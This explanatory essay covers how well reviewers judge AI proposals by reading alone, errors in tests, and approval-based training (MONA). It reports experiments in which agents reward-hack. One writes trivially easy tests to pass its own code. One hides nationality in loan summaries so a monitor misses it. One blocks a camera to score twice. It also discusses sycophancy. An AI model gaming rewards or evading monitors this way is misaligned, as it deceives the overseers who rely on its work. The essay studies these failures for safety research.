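# How well reviewers can judge AI-proposed actions without running or testing them

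## What judging by reading means and how its accuracy is measured

AI systems write changes to software, design experiments and draw up plans, and someone usually has to decide whether the work is good before anyone acts on it. For example, Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python, printed two-digit years wrongly for dates before the year 1000. An AI coding agent proposed a one-line fix: `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`. This pads the year to four digits and keeps the last two, so 476 becomes "0476" and then "76", which is right. A reader who knows Python will probably approve the fix.

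The line crashes because its file defines a function named `format`, which Python uses instead of the built-in one. Django's `format` expects a date, so it raises an error when given the number 476. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked a language model whether this fix would give the same test results as another agent's working fix. With no set procedure for reading the code, the model treated `format` as the built-in function and answered yes. When the prompt required it to look up the functions it relied on, it found the definition in the file and answered no. Running the relevant test would have shown the crash immediately.

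The fix is a *proposal*, an action written down before anyone carries it out. Experiment designs and steps in a plan are also proposals. The *reviewer* is the person or model that judges the proposal. *Execution* means running the code, doing the experiment or carrying out the plan, and observing what happens. In *inspection-only review*, the reviewer judges a proposal by reading and reasoning, without running, testing or carrying out any of it. The verdict can determine whether the action goes ahead, and developers can also use it as a reward when training the model that wrote the proposal.

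### What the reviewer has in hand

Studies of review often mix three situations. In the first, nobody has run anything, and the reviewer has only the proposal and its context. In the second, the author has run something and the reviewer reads the log. In the third, the reviewer runs the proposal, so they are no longer judging by reading alone.

Reading a log still counts as inspection, but the log is evidence from execution, and the agent chose what to execute. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports that come with the tests from the developers' own fix. When the two commercial agents failed a task, their patch had passed the agent's own checks in 81 to 100% of cases. Passing tests in a log do little to distinguish good patches from bad ones if nearly all the bad ones have them too. Even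 a reasonable test can pass on a bad patch. In one case from *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), an automatically written test failed on Django's old code and passed on the agent's patch, as a good test should. But the test covered only part of what the fix had to do, and the patch failed the official tests.

In some studies, reviewers run nothing themselves but are told the result of a test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects read AI-written patches. The maintainers could not run tests, but METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader. Their error rates therefore belong with those of people who read a log, and don't measure how well people judge code that nobody has run.

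A reviewer who searches the whole code base but runs nothing is still judging by reading, because a search returns what somebody has written. In the Django case, it returned everything the reviewer needed. Ugare and Chandra gave their model up to 100 steps to open files and search the repository, but they had not installed the libraries that the project's code needs to run. They also switched off the version history so that the model could not look at the project's past changes. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction, counting commands that list, print or search files as exploration and commands that run tests or scripts as execution.

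The boundary between reading and execution is sometimes unclear. Ugare and Chandra let their model run small stand-alone scripts, for instance to see how Python's text-matching rules treat an odd input. Such a script runs code, but none of the proposed code, so using it is closer to consulting a manual. Running a script that included the patched function would count as execution.

### Why reviewers fall back on reading

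Running code takes time and money. As Lin and colleagues point out, a full test suite can take from several minutes to hours, and somebody has to maintain a working environment for every project and release. An experiment may take months. Other proposals are dangerous to try or impossible to undo. If a command wrongly deletes customer records, running it reveals the mistake only after the records are gone. A test copy of the database helps to the extent that it resembles the real one.

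Thorough reading has also become less common. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at one large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Compared with the time before AI wrote code, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews, while 22% leaned toward finding it easier. Overly large changes had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. These are self-reports from one employer, and only about 9% of those invited took part, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

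In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, though 78% of respondents thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. The researchers suspect that overload drives people to the tools, but the tools may also add to the load. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) followed projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer and found that people then submitted about 8% more pull requests (code changes offered for approval), bots submitted about 5% more, and maintainers' total workload rose.

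A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, had similar results, though CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Kerner (2026) reported on it in the VentureBeat article *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests, which involves little reading.

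A change can also be correct but hard to judge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, separates correctness from *reviewability*. A change is reviewable if it comes with enough context, evidence and human accountability to justify the reviewer's effort. A correct patch with no stated reason may therefore be less reviewable than an unfinished one with a clear account of its limits.

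### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Suppose a reviewer reads 250 patches, of which 200 are good and 50 bad. The *base rate* is the share of all patches that are good, here 80%. If the reviewer approves 10 of the 50 bad patches, the *false acceptance rate* is 20%. If the reviewer rejects 30 of the 200 good ones, the *false rejection rate* is 15%. Overall accuracy is then 84%, only 4 percentage points higher than if the reviewer had approved every patch without reading it.

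A single accuracy figure can also hide which kind of mistake a method reduces. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches, Ugare and Chandra's stricter way of reading raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%. Most of the gain came from pairs that behaved alike, where errors fell from 22% to 7%. On pairs that behaved differently, the model missed the difference in 17.1% of cases, down from 21.4%. If judging that a patch behaves like a known good one counts as approving it, the method mainly reduced false alarms and did much less to prevent the approval of bad patches.

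A reviewer's usefulness depends on the quality of the work being reviewed. For example, a reviewer who approves 90% of good patches and 50% of bad ones would not be equally useful for 1,000 patches from a mediocre author and 1,000 from a very good one.

| Of 1,000 patches | 70% are good | 95% are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good patches approved | 630 | 855 |
| Bad patches approved | 150 | 25 |
| Total approved | 780 | 880 |
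| Bad share of the approved patches | 19% | 2.8% |
| Bad share with no review | 30% | 5% |
| Good patches turned down | 70 | 95 |
| Bad patches turned down | 150 | 25 |

With the mediocre author, review cuts the share of bad patches among merged patches from 30% to 19%. Because the reviewer approves 90% of good patches and 50% of bad ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a patch is good by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, whatever the odds were beforehand. Odds of 700 to 300 become 630 to 150, and odds of 950 to 50 become 855 to 25.

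The same reviewer looks worse with the very good author. The reviewer rejected 120 patches, but 95 of them were fine, so about four in five rejections were mistaken. Accuracy is 88%, below the 95% that approving everything would achieve. The review may still be worth having if one bad patch does more damage than four needless rejections, but the accuracy figure doesn't reflect that difference in damage.

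Some studies ask the reviewer which of two proposals is better instead of asking for a yes or no. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the reviewer picks the better one, and guessing gives 50%. Other studies ask the reviewer to score each proposal. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is then the chance that a random good proposal gets a higher score than a random bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two good patches score 0.9 and 0.4, and two bad ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The good patch scores higher in three of the four possible good-bad pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

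Pairwise accuracy and AUC are similar measures, but they can give different results for the same reviewer. Pairwise tests often compare two answers to the same task, whereas AUC normally compares good and bad proposals across different tasks. A reviewer who merely gives higher scores to easy tasks can therefore get a decent AUC without being able to tell which of two answers to the same task is right. Neither measure sets the score above which a proposal should go ahead. Someone has to choose that threshold, and the choice determines the balance between false acceptances and false rejections.

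*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that prove right. If a reviewer is 80% confident in each of 100 verdicts and 60 prove right, the reviewer is overconfident by 20 points. A well-calibrated reviewer may still not be useful. Someone who gives every patch a 70% chance of being good, when 70% of them are good, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5, because the estimates don't separate good patches from bad ones.

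When the correct verdict isn't known for certain, researchers often report how much two reviewers agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects that agreement for chance, with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree fully. Suppose two reviewers each approve 80 of 100 patches and give the same verdict on 80 of the 100. If each approved patches at random at that rate, they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Kappa can be high even when both reviewers are wrong, because they can miss the same problems.

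### Tests make mistakes too

Calculating any of these measures except kappa requires knowing which proposals were really good, and for code this is usually determined by tests. Researchers on automatic program repair call a patch *plausible* if it passes a given test suite. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a patch is correct only if the program behaves as intended across everything it is meant to handle, and that a finite test suite covers only part of that.

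Another Django bug report concerned how a function named `escape()` formats its output. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch that makes the requested change and passes every existing test, but omits a necessary adjustment in `urlize()`, a function further along that processes web addresses. The developers' tests don't catch the omission because they check only what `escape()` returns.

The share of test-passing patches found to be wrong depends on how thoroughly they are checked. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 tasks, in which 7.8% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses a stricter check that adds tests for code that a patch affects but the old tests never reach. It then generates wrong patches that pass the existing tests and writes more tests to catch them. According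 to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), suites built this way rejected 19.71% of the patches that had passed before, and the top score on the benchmark fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. These rates come from different sets of patches, which is why Wu and colleagues decline to pool such figures.

Stronger tests still miss some wrong patches. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 484 wrong patches that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. The study's new tests catch 264 of them. For many of the other tasks, the reference solution was the only correct patch that passed, so there was no independent correct patch to confirm that a new test was fair.

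Sometimes the software that runs the tests or reads their results is at fault. *UTBoost* (2025) found that the program that reads SWE-bench's test results had missed many tests, so 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified were counted as passes. Wu and colleagues mention an older setup for repairing PHP, a programming language, in which the patched program helped determine whether its own tests passed.

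Tests also reject correct work. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), two authors inspected 50 failed repairs by hand and found three legitimate ones (6%, with an uncertainty range of 2.1 to 16.2%) that the test had rejected for not following one particular implementation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, are broken. Some of the tests require details that the task never mentioned, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

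Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests, after correcting for inconsistency among the maintainers. Some of those rejections concerned only style or wordy code, which tests do not measure. METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the same projects had previously accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. If all the original decisions were correct, the false rejection rate was 32%, although METR attributes part of it to taste.

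A study that scores reviewers against tests is therefore comparing two imperfect measurements, and it counts errors in the tests as errors by the reviewer. Suppose 1,000 patches passed their tests and 78 of them are wrong, as the 7.8% estimate implies. A reviewer who makes no mistakes would reject those 78, and the study would record a false rejection rate of 7.8%. A model trained to predict test results could approve all 1,000 and get a perfect score.

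## Training on approval given before the outcome is known

Errors in a test do more harm when developers train a model on the test's results. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. If a wrong patch passes its tests, training reinforces the behavior that produced it. An *outcome reward* depends on what happened after someone carried out the action, while an *approval reward* depends on how good the action looks before anyone knows the results.

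Developers might withhold results from a reviewer because an agent can influence how its results look. Suppose a company trains an agent to cut the cost of customer support without increasing complaints. The agent moves the complaint form to a page that few customers find, then dismisses half the support staff. Costs fall, complaints stay level, and a reviewer who sees those figures rewards both steps. A reviewer who read only the proposal to move the form would see little reason to approve it.

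This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls it multi-step if it takes at least two steps that earn the reward only in combination. Hiding the form saves no money by itself, and dismissing staff with the form in plain view would bring in complaints. In a single-step hack, one bad action earns a high reward directly, as when a chatbot tells a user what they want to hear and gets a good rating.

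Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, which fails if nobody notices. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose rewarding each step only for what it achieves immediately and what a reviewer expects it to contribute later, not for its actual later consequences. Training then gives the agent no incentive to set up a multi-step hack, even one that no reviewer could detect.

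### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea goes back to *Approval directed agents* (Christiano, 2014), which describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an artificial agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano offered this as an alternative to building machines that pursue goals, which requires designers to make sure the goals are acceptable.

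Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation, later argued for *process-based supervision*, in which people break a task into parts they can understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, used the name for a somewhat different scheme that he credits mainly to Christiano. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, describes Karnofsky's version after a long exchange with him. The AI system thinks in a closed environment with no internet access or human contact, possibly for hours and in ways nobody can follow, and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. For a small share of the proposals, a reviewer rates the step before anyone carries it out. Training uses this rating, and not the step's later effects, to adjust only the thinking done since the previous step.

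MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. A blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*, explains the method less formally than the paper. In the discussion below the post, Shah confirmed to Byrnes that MONA is the same idea as the scheme in Byrnes's essay. The paper added a mathematical statement and experiments.

The term "process supervision" is also used, confusingly, for grading every step of a solution instead of just the answer, as researchers have done when training models on maths problems. If the training method is otherwise standard, rewards for later steps, including the final answer, still count toward the earlier ones. A step can then earn credit both for looking good and for leading to a high final score. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this teaches a model to exploit the final score while appearing to follow the right process. A developer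 therefore decides separately whether to let the reviewer see results and whether to let later rewards count toward earlier steps, and MONA does neither.

### The two training objectives

An agent's *policy*, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that satisfies

π(sᵢ) = argmax [ r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E( γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(s_T, a_T) ) ]

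- sᵢ is the situation at step i, and aᵢ is the action the policy chooses there.
- r(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the reward for taking that action in that situation.
- T is the last step of the task.
- γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its value.
- E is the expected value, an average over the different ways the rest of the task might go.
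- argmax means that the policy chooses the action that makes the whole bracket as large as possible.

Everything inside E comes from later steps. That is how training teaches an agent to accept a cost now for a gain later, and also how it teaches multi-step hacks. MONA removes that part and adds the reviewer's judgement:

π(sᵢ) = argmax [ rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and rᴬ is the approval, the reviewer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is "myopic" because it covers only the current step, while the approval is "non-myopic" because the reviewer considers later steps. MONA allows some execution, since rᴵ can depend on the step's own result, such as whether a piece of code runs.

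Even when ordinary training includes the reviewer's grade for each step, it can teach the agent a different action than MONA does. Suppose the reviewer gives the proposal to hide the complaint form −1 point, and the later savings bring an undiscounted reward of 10 points. Ordinary training credits the step with −1 + 10 = 9 points, against 0 for leaving the form alone, so the agent learns to hide it despite the bad grade. MONA credits the step with only the −1, so the agent learns to leave the form where it is.

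Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using causal diagrams. When an agent trained with MONA chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence only the current situation, the immediate reward and the current approval. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by making the current step look better to the reviewer than it is.

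### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods received the same feedback, so in the main comparisons they differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

In one task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy read the tests and scored each for valid input and correct expected output. It did not score how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the code depended on the share of the tests it passed, with a penalty for length. One problem was to determine whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. Ten correct tests that all used such triangles would get full marks, and a program that always answers "True" would pass them all.

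Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests of this kind. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on tests it had never seen. MONA produced a lower measured reward and better code, and this result held across ten training runs of each method. The model also wrote some easy tests during MONA training, but the training did not reinforce them. The model was already so good at such problems that the researchers had to instruct it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the starting point was artificial.

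The second task concerned fictional loan applications. The model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the legitimate information predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent and the MONA agent both soon learned to avoid the monitor's penalties, so inspecting the summaries did not distinguish them. However, the ordinary agent's decisions were almost always the rewarded ones, and they changed when the researchers altered only the nationality on the application. It had learned to include nationality in the summary in a form that the monitor missed. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and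 altering the nationality did not change its decisions.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera then sees the box and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with another box, it can push two boxes into the hole and collect two points. The approval for each action came from a computed solution to the intended task, so the experimenters could make it perfect or add random errors. They could also vary how many steps ahead training took into account.

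With perfect approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did what the designers intended, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. Errors in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but even with large errors, an agent with some intermediate horizon performed well without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, because nothing rewarded the early pushes.

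The researchers also trained neural networks on the grid, and two of three ordinary runs learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures from data released with the original work. By the end of training, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. For MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

These tasks are very different from a long project with a human reviewer. The two language-model tasks have only two steps each, and the reviewer's judgement in the grid task comes from a known solution. Shah said the team had tried more realistic settings but found it hard at the time to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models.

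### When outcomes find their way into the approval

A developer who doubts a reviewer's forecasts might try to replace them with a measured result. Farquhar and colleagues tested one way to do this on the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model, which training did not change, read it and made the loan decision. The reward for that decision was then used as the approval for the summary. The optimisation was still myopic, because the agent received no reward from its own later decision.

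Reward hacking returned when the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality, and altering the nationality again changed the decisions. Cutting off later rewards did not prevent this because the approval now reflected the result.

The paper lists six ways of building approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. An agent organising a conference, for example, might propose booking a particular hall.

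1. The reviewer predicts how they would organise the rest of the conference themselves, and approves the booking if it would help them do so. This is one of the safest methods and the most restrictive, because a hall that only a more capable organiser could make use of gets no credit.

2. The reviewer predicts how useful the booking will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. The hall might suit an agent that can coordinate 40 suppliers at once, even if the reviewer could not. Farquhar and colleagues used this kind of approval in their main experiments and expect it often to be the right choice, since plans are easier to evaluate than to devise and carry out.

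3. The reviewer delegates the prediction to someone better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. The agent can then get credit for plans that the reviewer would not have understood. But traders might notice that a step sets up a hack, correctly predict a high reward and bid accordingly, without the reviewer ever learning why.

4. The reviewer completes the task in a realistic simulator, or in reality, and bases approval on the reward they obtain. This rules out hacks that the reviewer would almost never complete. It still allows the agent to nudge the reviewer into completing one unknowingly, which is what happened with the frozen copy in the loan task.

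5. The agent completes the task in a simulator, and the reviewer bases approval on the result. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator at least gives the agent no reward for exploiting features of the real world that it leaves out.

6. The agent completes the task in reality, and the reviewer calculates the same reward that ordinary training would have used. The conference takes place, and its success determines the approval for booking the hall. MONA then has no advantage left.

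Only the methods based purely on prediction count as inspection-only review, though they can be slow and expensive. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers could put thousands of hours of human work into studying an action's likely consequences, as long as nobody checks what actually happened.

### Whether such agents could get a project done

An agent that avoids reward hacking will not attract many developers if a competitor's agent gets far more done. The case that approval training can compete rests on three premises:

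- Reviewers can tell useful steps from useless ones by reading.
- Training finds the steps that reviewers rate best.
- Such steps add up to a finished project.

Two proofs by Farquhar and colleagues show that the conclusion holds under ideal conditions. If the approval for each step equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect from there, MONA finds a best possible policy. If it equals the future reward that a particular expert would collect, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Suppose a chess player could state exactly how likely they would be to win after each available move. An agent that always chose the move with the highest probability would win at least as often as the player, who sometimes picks a worse move. Both proofs assume the first two premises, since they require approval without errors and training that works perfectly.

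Byrnes agrees that the scheme avoids rewarding harmful actions whose effects reviewers fail to notice. His main complaint is that an agent trained this way may be unable to accomplish anything significant.

Byrnes first questions whether a reviewer can judge a step without having followed the project. His example is an AI system designing an airplane, which proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but to know that, the reviewer would need to understand much of the design so far, as well as aerospace engineering and metallurgy. Training rewards whatever gets the highest rating, so Byrnes argues that the review must be able to pick out the one useful proposal from 1,000 or even a million similar ones. It isn't enough for the reviewer to see the point of a good proposal once someone explains it.

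This standard is hard to meet when few of the possible actions are useful. If only one of 1,000 possible emails would advance the project, and the reviewer wrongly approves 1% of the others, about ten useless emails get through along with the useful one. But this assumes that the agent is equally likely to propose any of the 1,000. A language model trained on a lot of engineering text would probably start with better candidates. Byrnes warns that his argument assumes an AI that learns mainly by reinforcement, in the way he thinks the human brain does, and that it might not apply to language models.

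Reviewers could also spend more time on each step they check. In Karnofsky's scheme they check only a small share of steps, so each check can take a lot of work. If they check one step in 1,000, and a check takes 100 times as much work as the step, the project takes 10% more work. Byrnes suspects that a sound check could require redoing much of the project up to that point. If that meant repeating 1,000 steps each time, checking would double the total work. One commenter on the MONA post proposed having AI models argue about each step in front of a human judge and point out relevant passages from much earlier in the record. That might supply missing context with less work, if the judge can tell which model is right.

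Another objection is that reviewers can't tell from reading a proposal what the AI system already knows, even if they know the project well. Byrnes imagines a system developing a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. The system says it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes buying the American laser safety standard for $225. Reviewers can work out whether they would be unsure themselves, but not whether the system is, because it may already have the answer from something it read earlier. Training rewards the request if it sounds reasonable, whether or not the system is really unsure. Conversely, the system may lack a fact that seems obvious to the reviewer, so that a useful request looks like a waste of money.

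One unnecessary $225 purchase does little damage. The greater harm is that the system learns to seek the information reviewers think it needs, which may differ from what it actually needs. Byrnes notes that developers could reward honest requests if they could read a model's uncertainty from its internal workings, but he assumes they cannot.

His remaining objection is that some good steps have no explanation a reviewer could follow. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. A reviewer rating moves in advance would have marked it down, and training on those ratings would have discouraged it. This casts doubt on the premise that approved steps add up to a finished project, because some projects may depend on a step that no reviewer would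 approve.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They point out that the rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that leads to victory is good. In an open-ended task, a strange step that earns a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and people may be unable to tell which. In the blog post, they add that agents could still work at a speed and scale beyond any person, or devise new strategies and explain why they should work. The only good steps lost would then be those that nobody can be brought to understand beforehand. How much that matters depends on the task, and nobody has measured it for long projects.

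Shah did not answer these objections one by one. His most relevant replies went to another commenter, who asked whether training an agent to operate a computer this way would produce actions that please the judges but achieve nothing. If the agent is booking a restaurant table, a careless reviewer might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book". But the reviewer can see the history, so they should then approve going back, and they are unlikely to make the same mistake again right away. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful, and took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes. The argument works well for mistakes that soon become visible and are easy to undo, but a wrong bolt might not be noticed until the airplane is in service.

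For computer use, he also recommended letting the reviewer see the immediate result of each action (the next situation, sᵢ₊₁). A reviewer who sees the menu open will realise that the click was wrong. Shah considered this safe because the reviewer sees only one step's result. However, someone must carry out the action before the reviewer judges it, so the method would not suit an action that deletes records. It would also help less with the other examples. The immediate result of emailing the supplier is a sent email, and the answer may arrive days later. Seeing the laser standard bought would not show the reviewer what the system knew beforehand.

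The size of a step also matters. If each action is a single click, Shah would combine perhaps 100 clicks into one step for review. Larger steps let the agent plan more by itself and give the reviewer a more meaningful piece of work to judge, but they also leave more room for hacks within a step. The paper advises using the largest step that reviewers can evaluate accurately, while keeping it well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm.

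Neither side had changed its basic position by mid-2025. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) still ruled out MONA, mainly because he thought it would limit what AI systems can do. He also observed that the usual training of chatbots on human ratings already resembles MONA, which suggests that approval training can compete when the task is a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking in them. They wanted to study the trade-off before more capable systems made it necessary.

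### A learned reviewer in place of a perfect one

The near-perfect MONA result in Camera Dropbox relied on approval computed from the correct solution. In March 2026, Heath replaced this with approval learned from examples. He trained two simple classifiers on steps sampled from recorded episodes. One estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval reward was the difference between the two probabilities.

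In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. In most of the remaining episodes, it failed to do the task. Imperfect approval therefore seems to keep an agent safe but make it much less capable.

The experiment was too small to establish that. The best run had 1,536 training steps, while the original had about a million. An agent with so little training might have done badly under perfect approval too. Most settings had only one run, so chance could explain some of the differences. The absence of hacking is also hard to interpret, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole is unlikely to learn to block a camera first. Heath acknowledges these limits and says that longer training could bring either more competence or renewed hacking.

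The classifiers also had an advantage that a real reviewer might lack, because they learned from examples labelled as hacks. MONA is meant for situations in which nobody knows what hacking looks like.

### The case for showing reviewers simulated outcomes

Withholding results also has a drawback, because reviewers often misjudge what an action will lead to. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether 12 minutes is long enough to change trains. The chatbot says yes, and the traveller, who was hoping for that answer, gives it a high rating. Training on many such ratings produces *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. MONA can't prevent this, because the whole hack happens in one reply.

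Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose the opposite remedy of showing reviewers a simulated outcome before they rate the reply. In the example, the traveller would see themselves miss the connection and would rate the reply lower. Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes can encourage multi-step hacks, as it did when they rolled out the loan decisions. For future systems much more capable than people, they think it safer to keep approval based on prediction and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as giving reviewers better tools.

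The two remedies address different mistakes. Simulating the outcome helps if the reviewer made a bad forecast but would recognise a bad result, such as a missed train. It does harm if the agent can make a bad result look good, as with the falling support costs and the hidden complaint form. The simulation also has to be accurate. If it leaves out the long walk between platforms, it shows the traveller catching the train, and the flattering answer keeps its high rating.

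The loan experiment did not directly test Liang and colleagues' proposal, because the approval was an automatic score for the frozen copy's decision, and no person gave a rating after seeing a simulated outcome. A person might have objected to the decisions, but someone shown one loan at a time could easily have missed that nationality was affecting the results.

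## When a text contains enough to judge it

A reader can check some claims using only the text. For example, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is not a prime number, because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The mathematician Frank Nelson Cole, who presented these factors in 1903, had spent years looking for them by hand, but anyone can check them with one long multiplication. A chatbot's reply about changing trains, however, doesn't contain the distance between the platforms, so even a careful reader may be unable to tell whether the reply is right.

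Cole's two factors are a *certificate*, material inside a proposal that lets a reader confirm a claim without outside facts. The reader doesn't need to trust Cole or know how he found the factors. However, a failed certificate doesn't prove the opposite claim. If the multiplication had come out wrong, the number might still have had other factors.

Certificates can also settle questions that experts have failed to answer for decades. The Jacobian conjecture held that, for certain formulas that turn one list of numbers into another, two different inputs can never give the same output if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a counterexample that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the AI model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. A reader can check it by calculating the determinant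 and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Others confirmed it with proof-checking software within a day.

### Four obstacles to judging by reading

Many proposals depend on facts outside the text. Suppose a program gets a customer's balance from a bank's web service and multiplies it by 100 to convert dollars to cents. This is correct only if the service returns the balance in dollars, and a reviewer can't tell that from the program's text. The reviewer might find out from the service's documentation, if it is up to date, and would find out by sending the service a single request.

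Missing facts can also be hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The remaining seven were all cases where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count how many sound passages the systems also criticised.

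A text may contain every necessary fact and still require the reader to trace many steps. For example, suppose a rule halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1. A computer can do this almost instantly, but a reader who gets each step right 99% of the time would finish without an error only about a third of the time.

Chance also limits what a reviewer can predict. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, and researchers plan a trial with 50 patients in each group. The group taking the drug would still have fewer recoveries about 13% of the time. A reviewer who knew both recovery rates exactly could calculate the odds, but could not say which group would do better in this trial.

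The last obstacle is length. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than a person could. This started a long debate about whether a proof counts if nobody can read it in full. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026 is reportedly about 17 million lines long, according to Liu. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take someone more than 23 years of full-time work.

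That proof is in Lean, a language for writing proofs as code that a computer can check step by step. The checker needs no outside facts, so the proof is still a certificate, although it is too long for a person to read in full. People still have to confirm that the theorem's statement and definitions mean what they should. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that these are usually far shorter than the proof, but mistakes in them matter. In one project it describes, a shortcut in a definition led the checker to accept 34 of 71 solutions without a real proof.

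Experts make mistakes even in short statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false, and the journal's expert referees had let the omission through.

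### What Rice's theorem rules out

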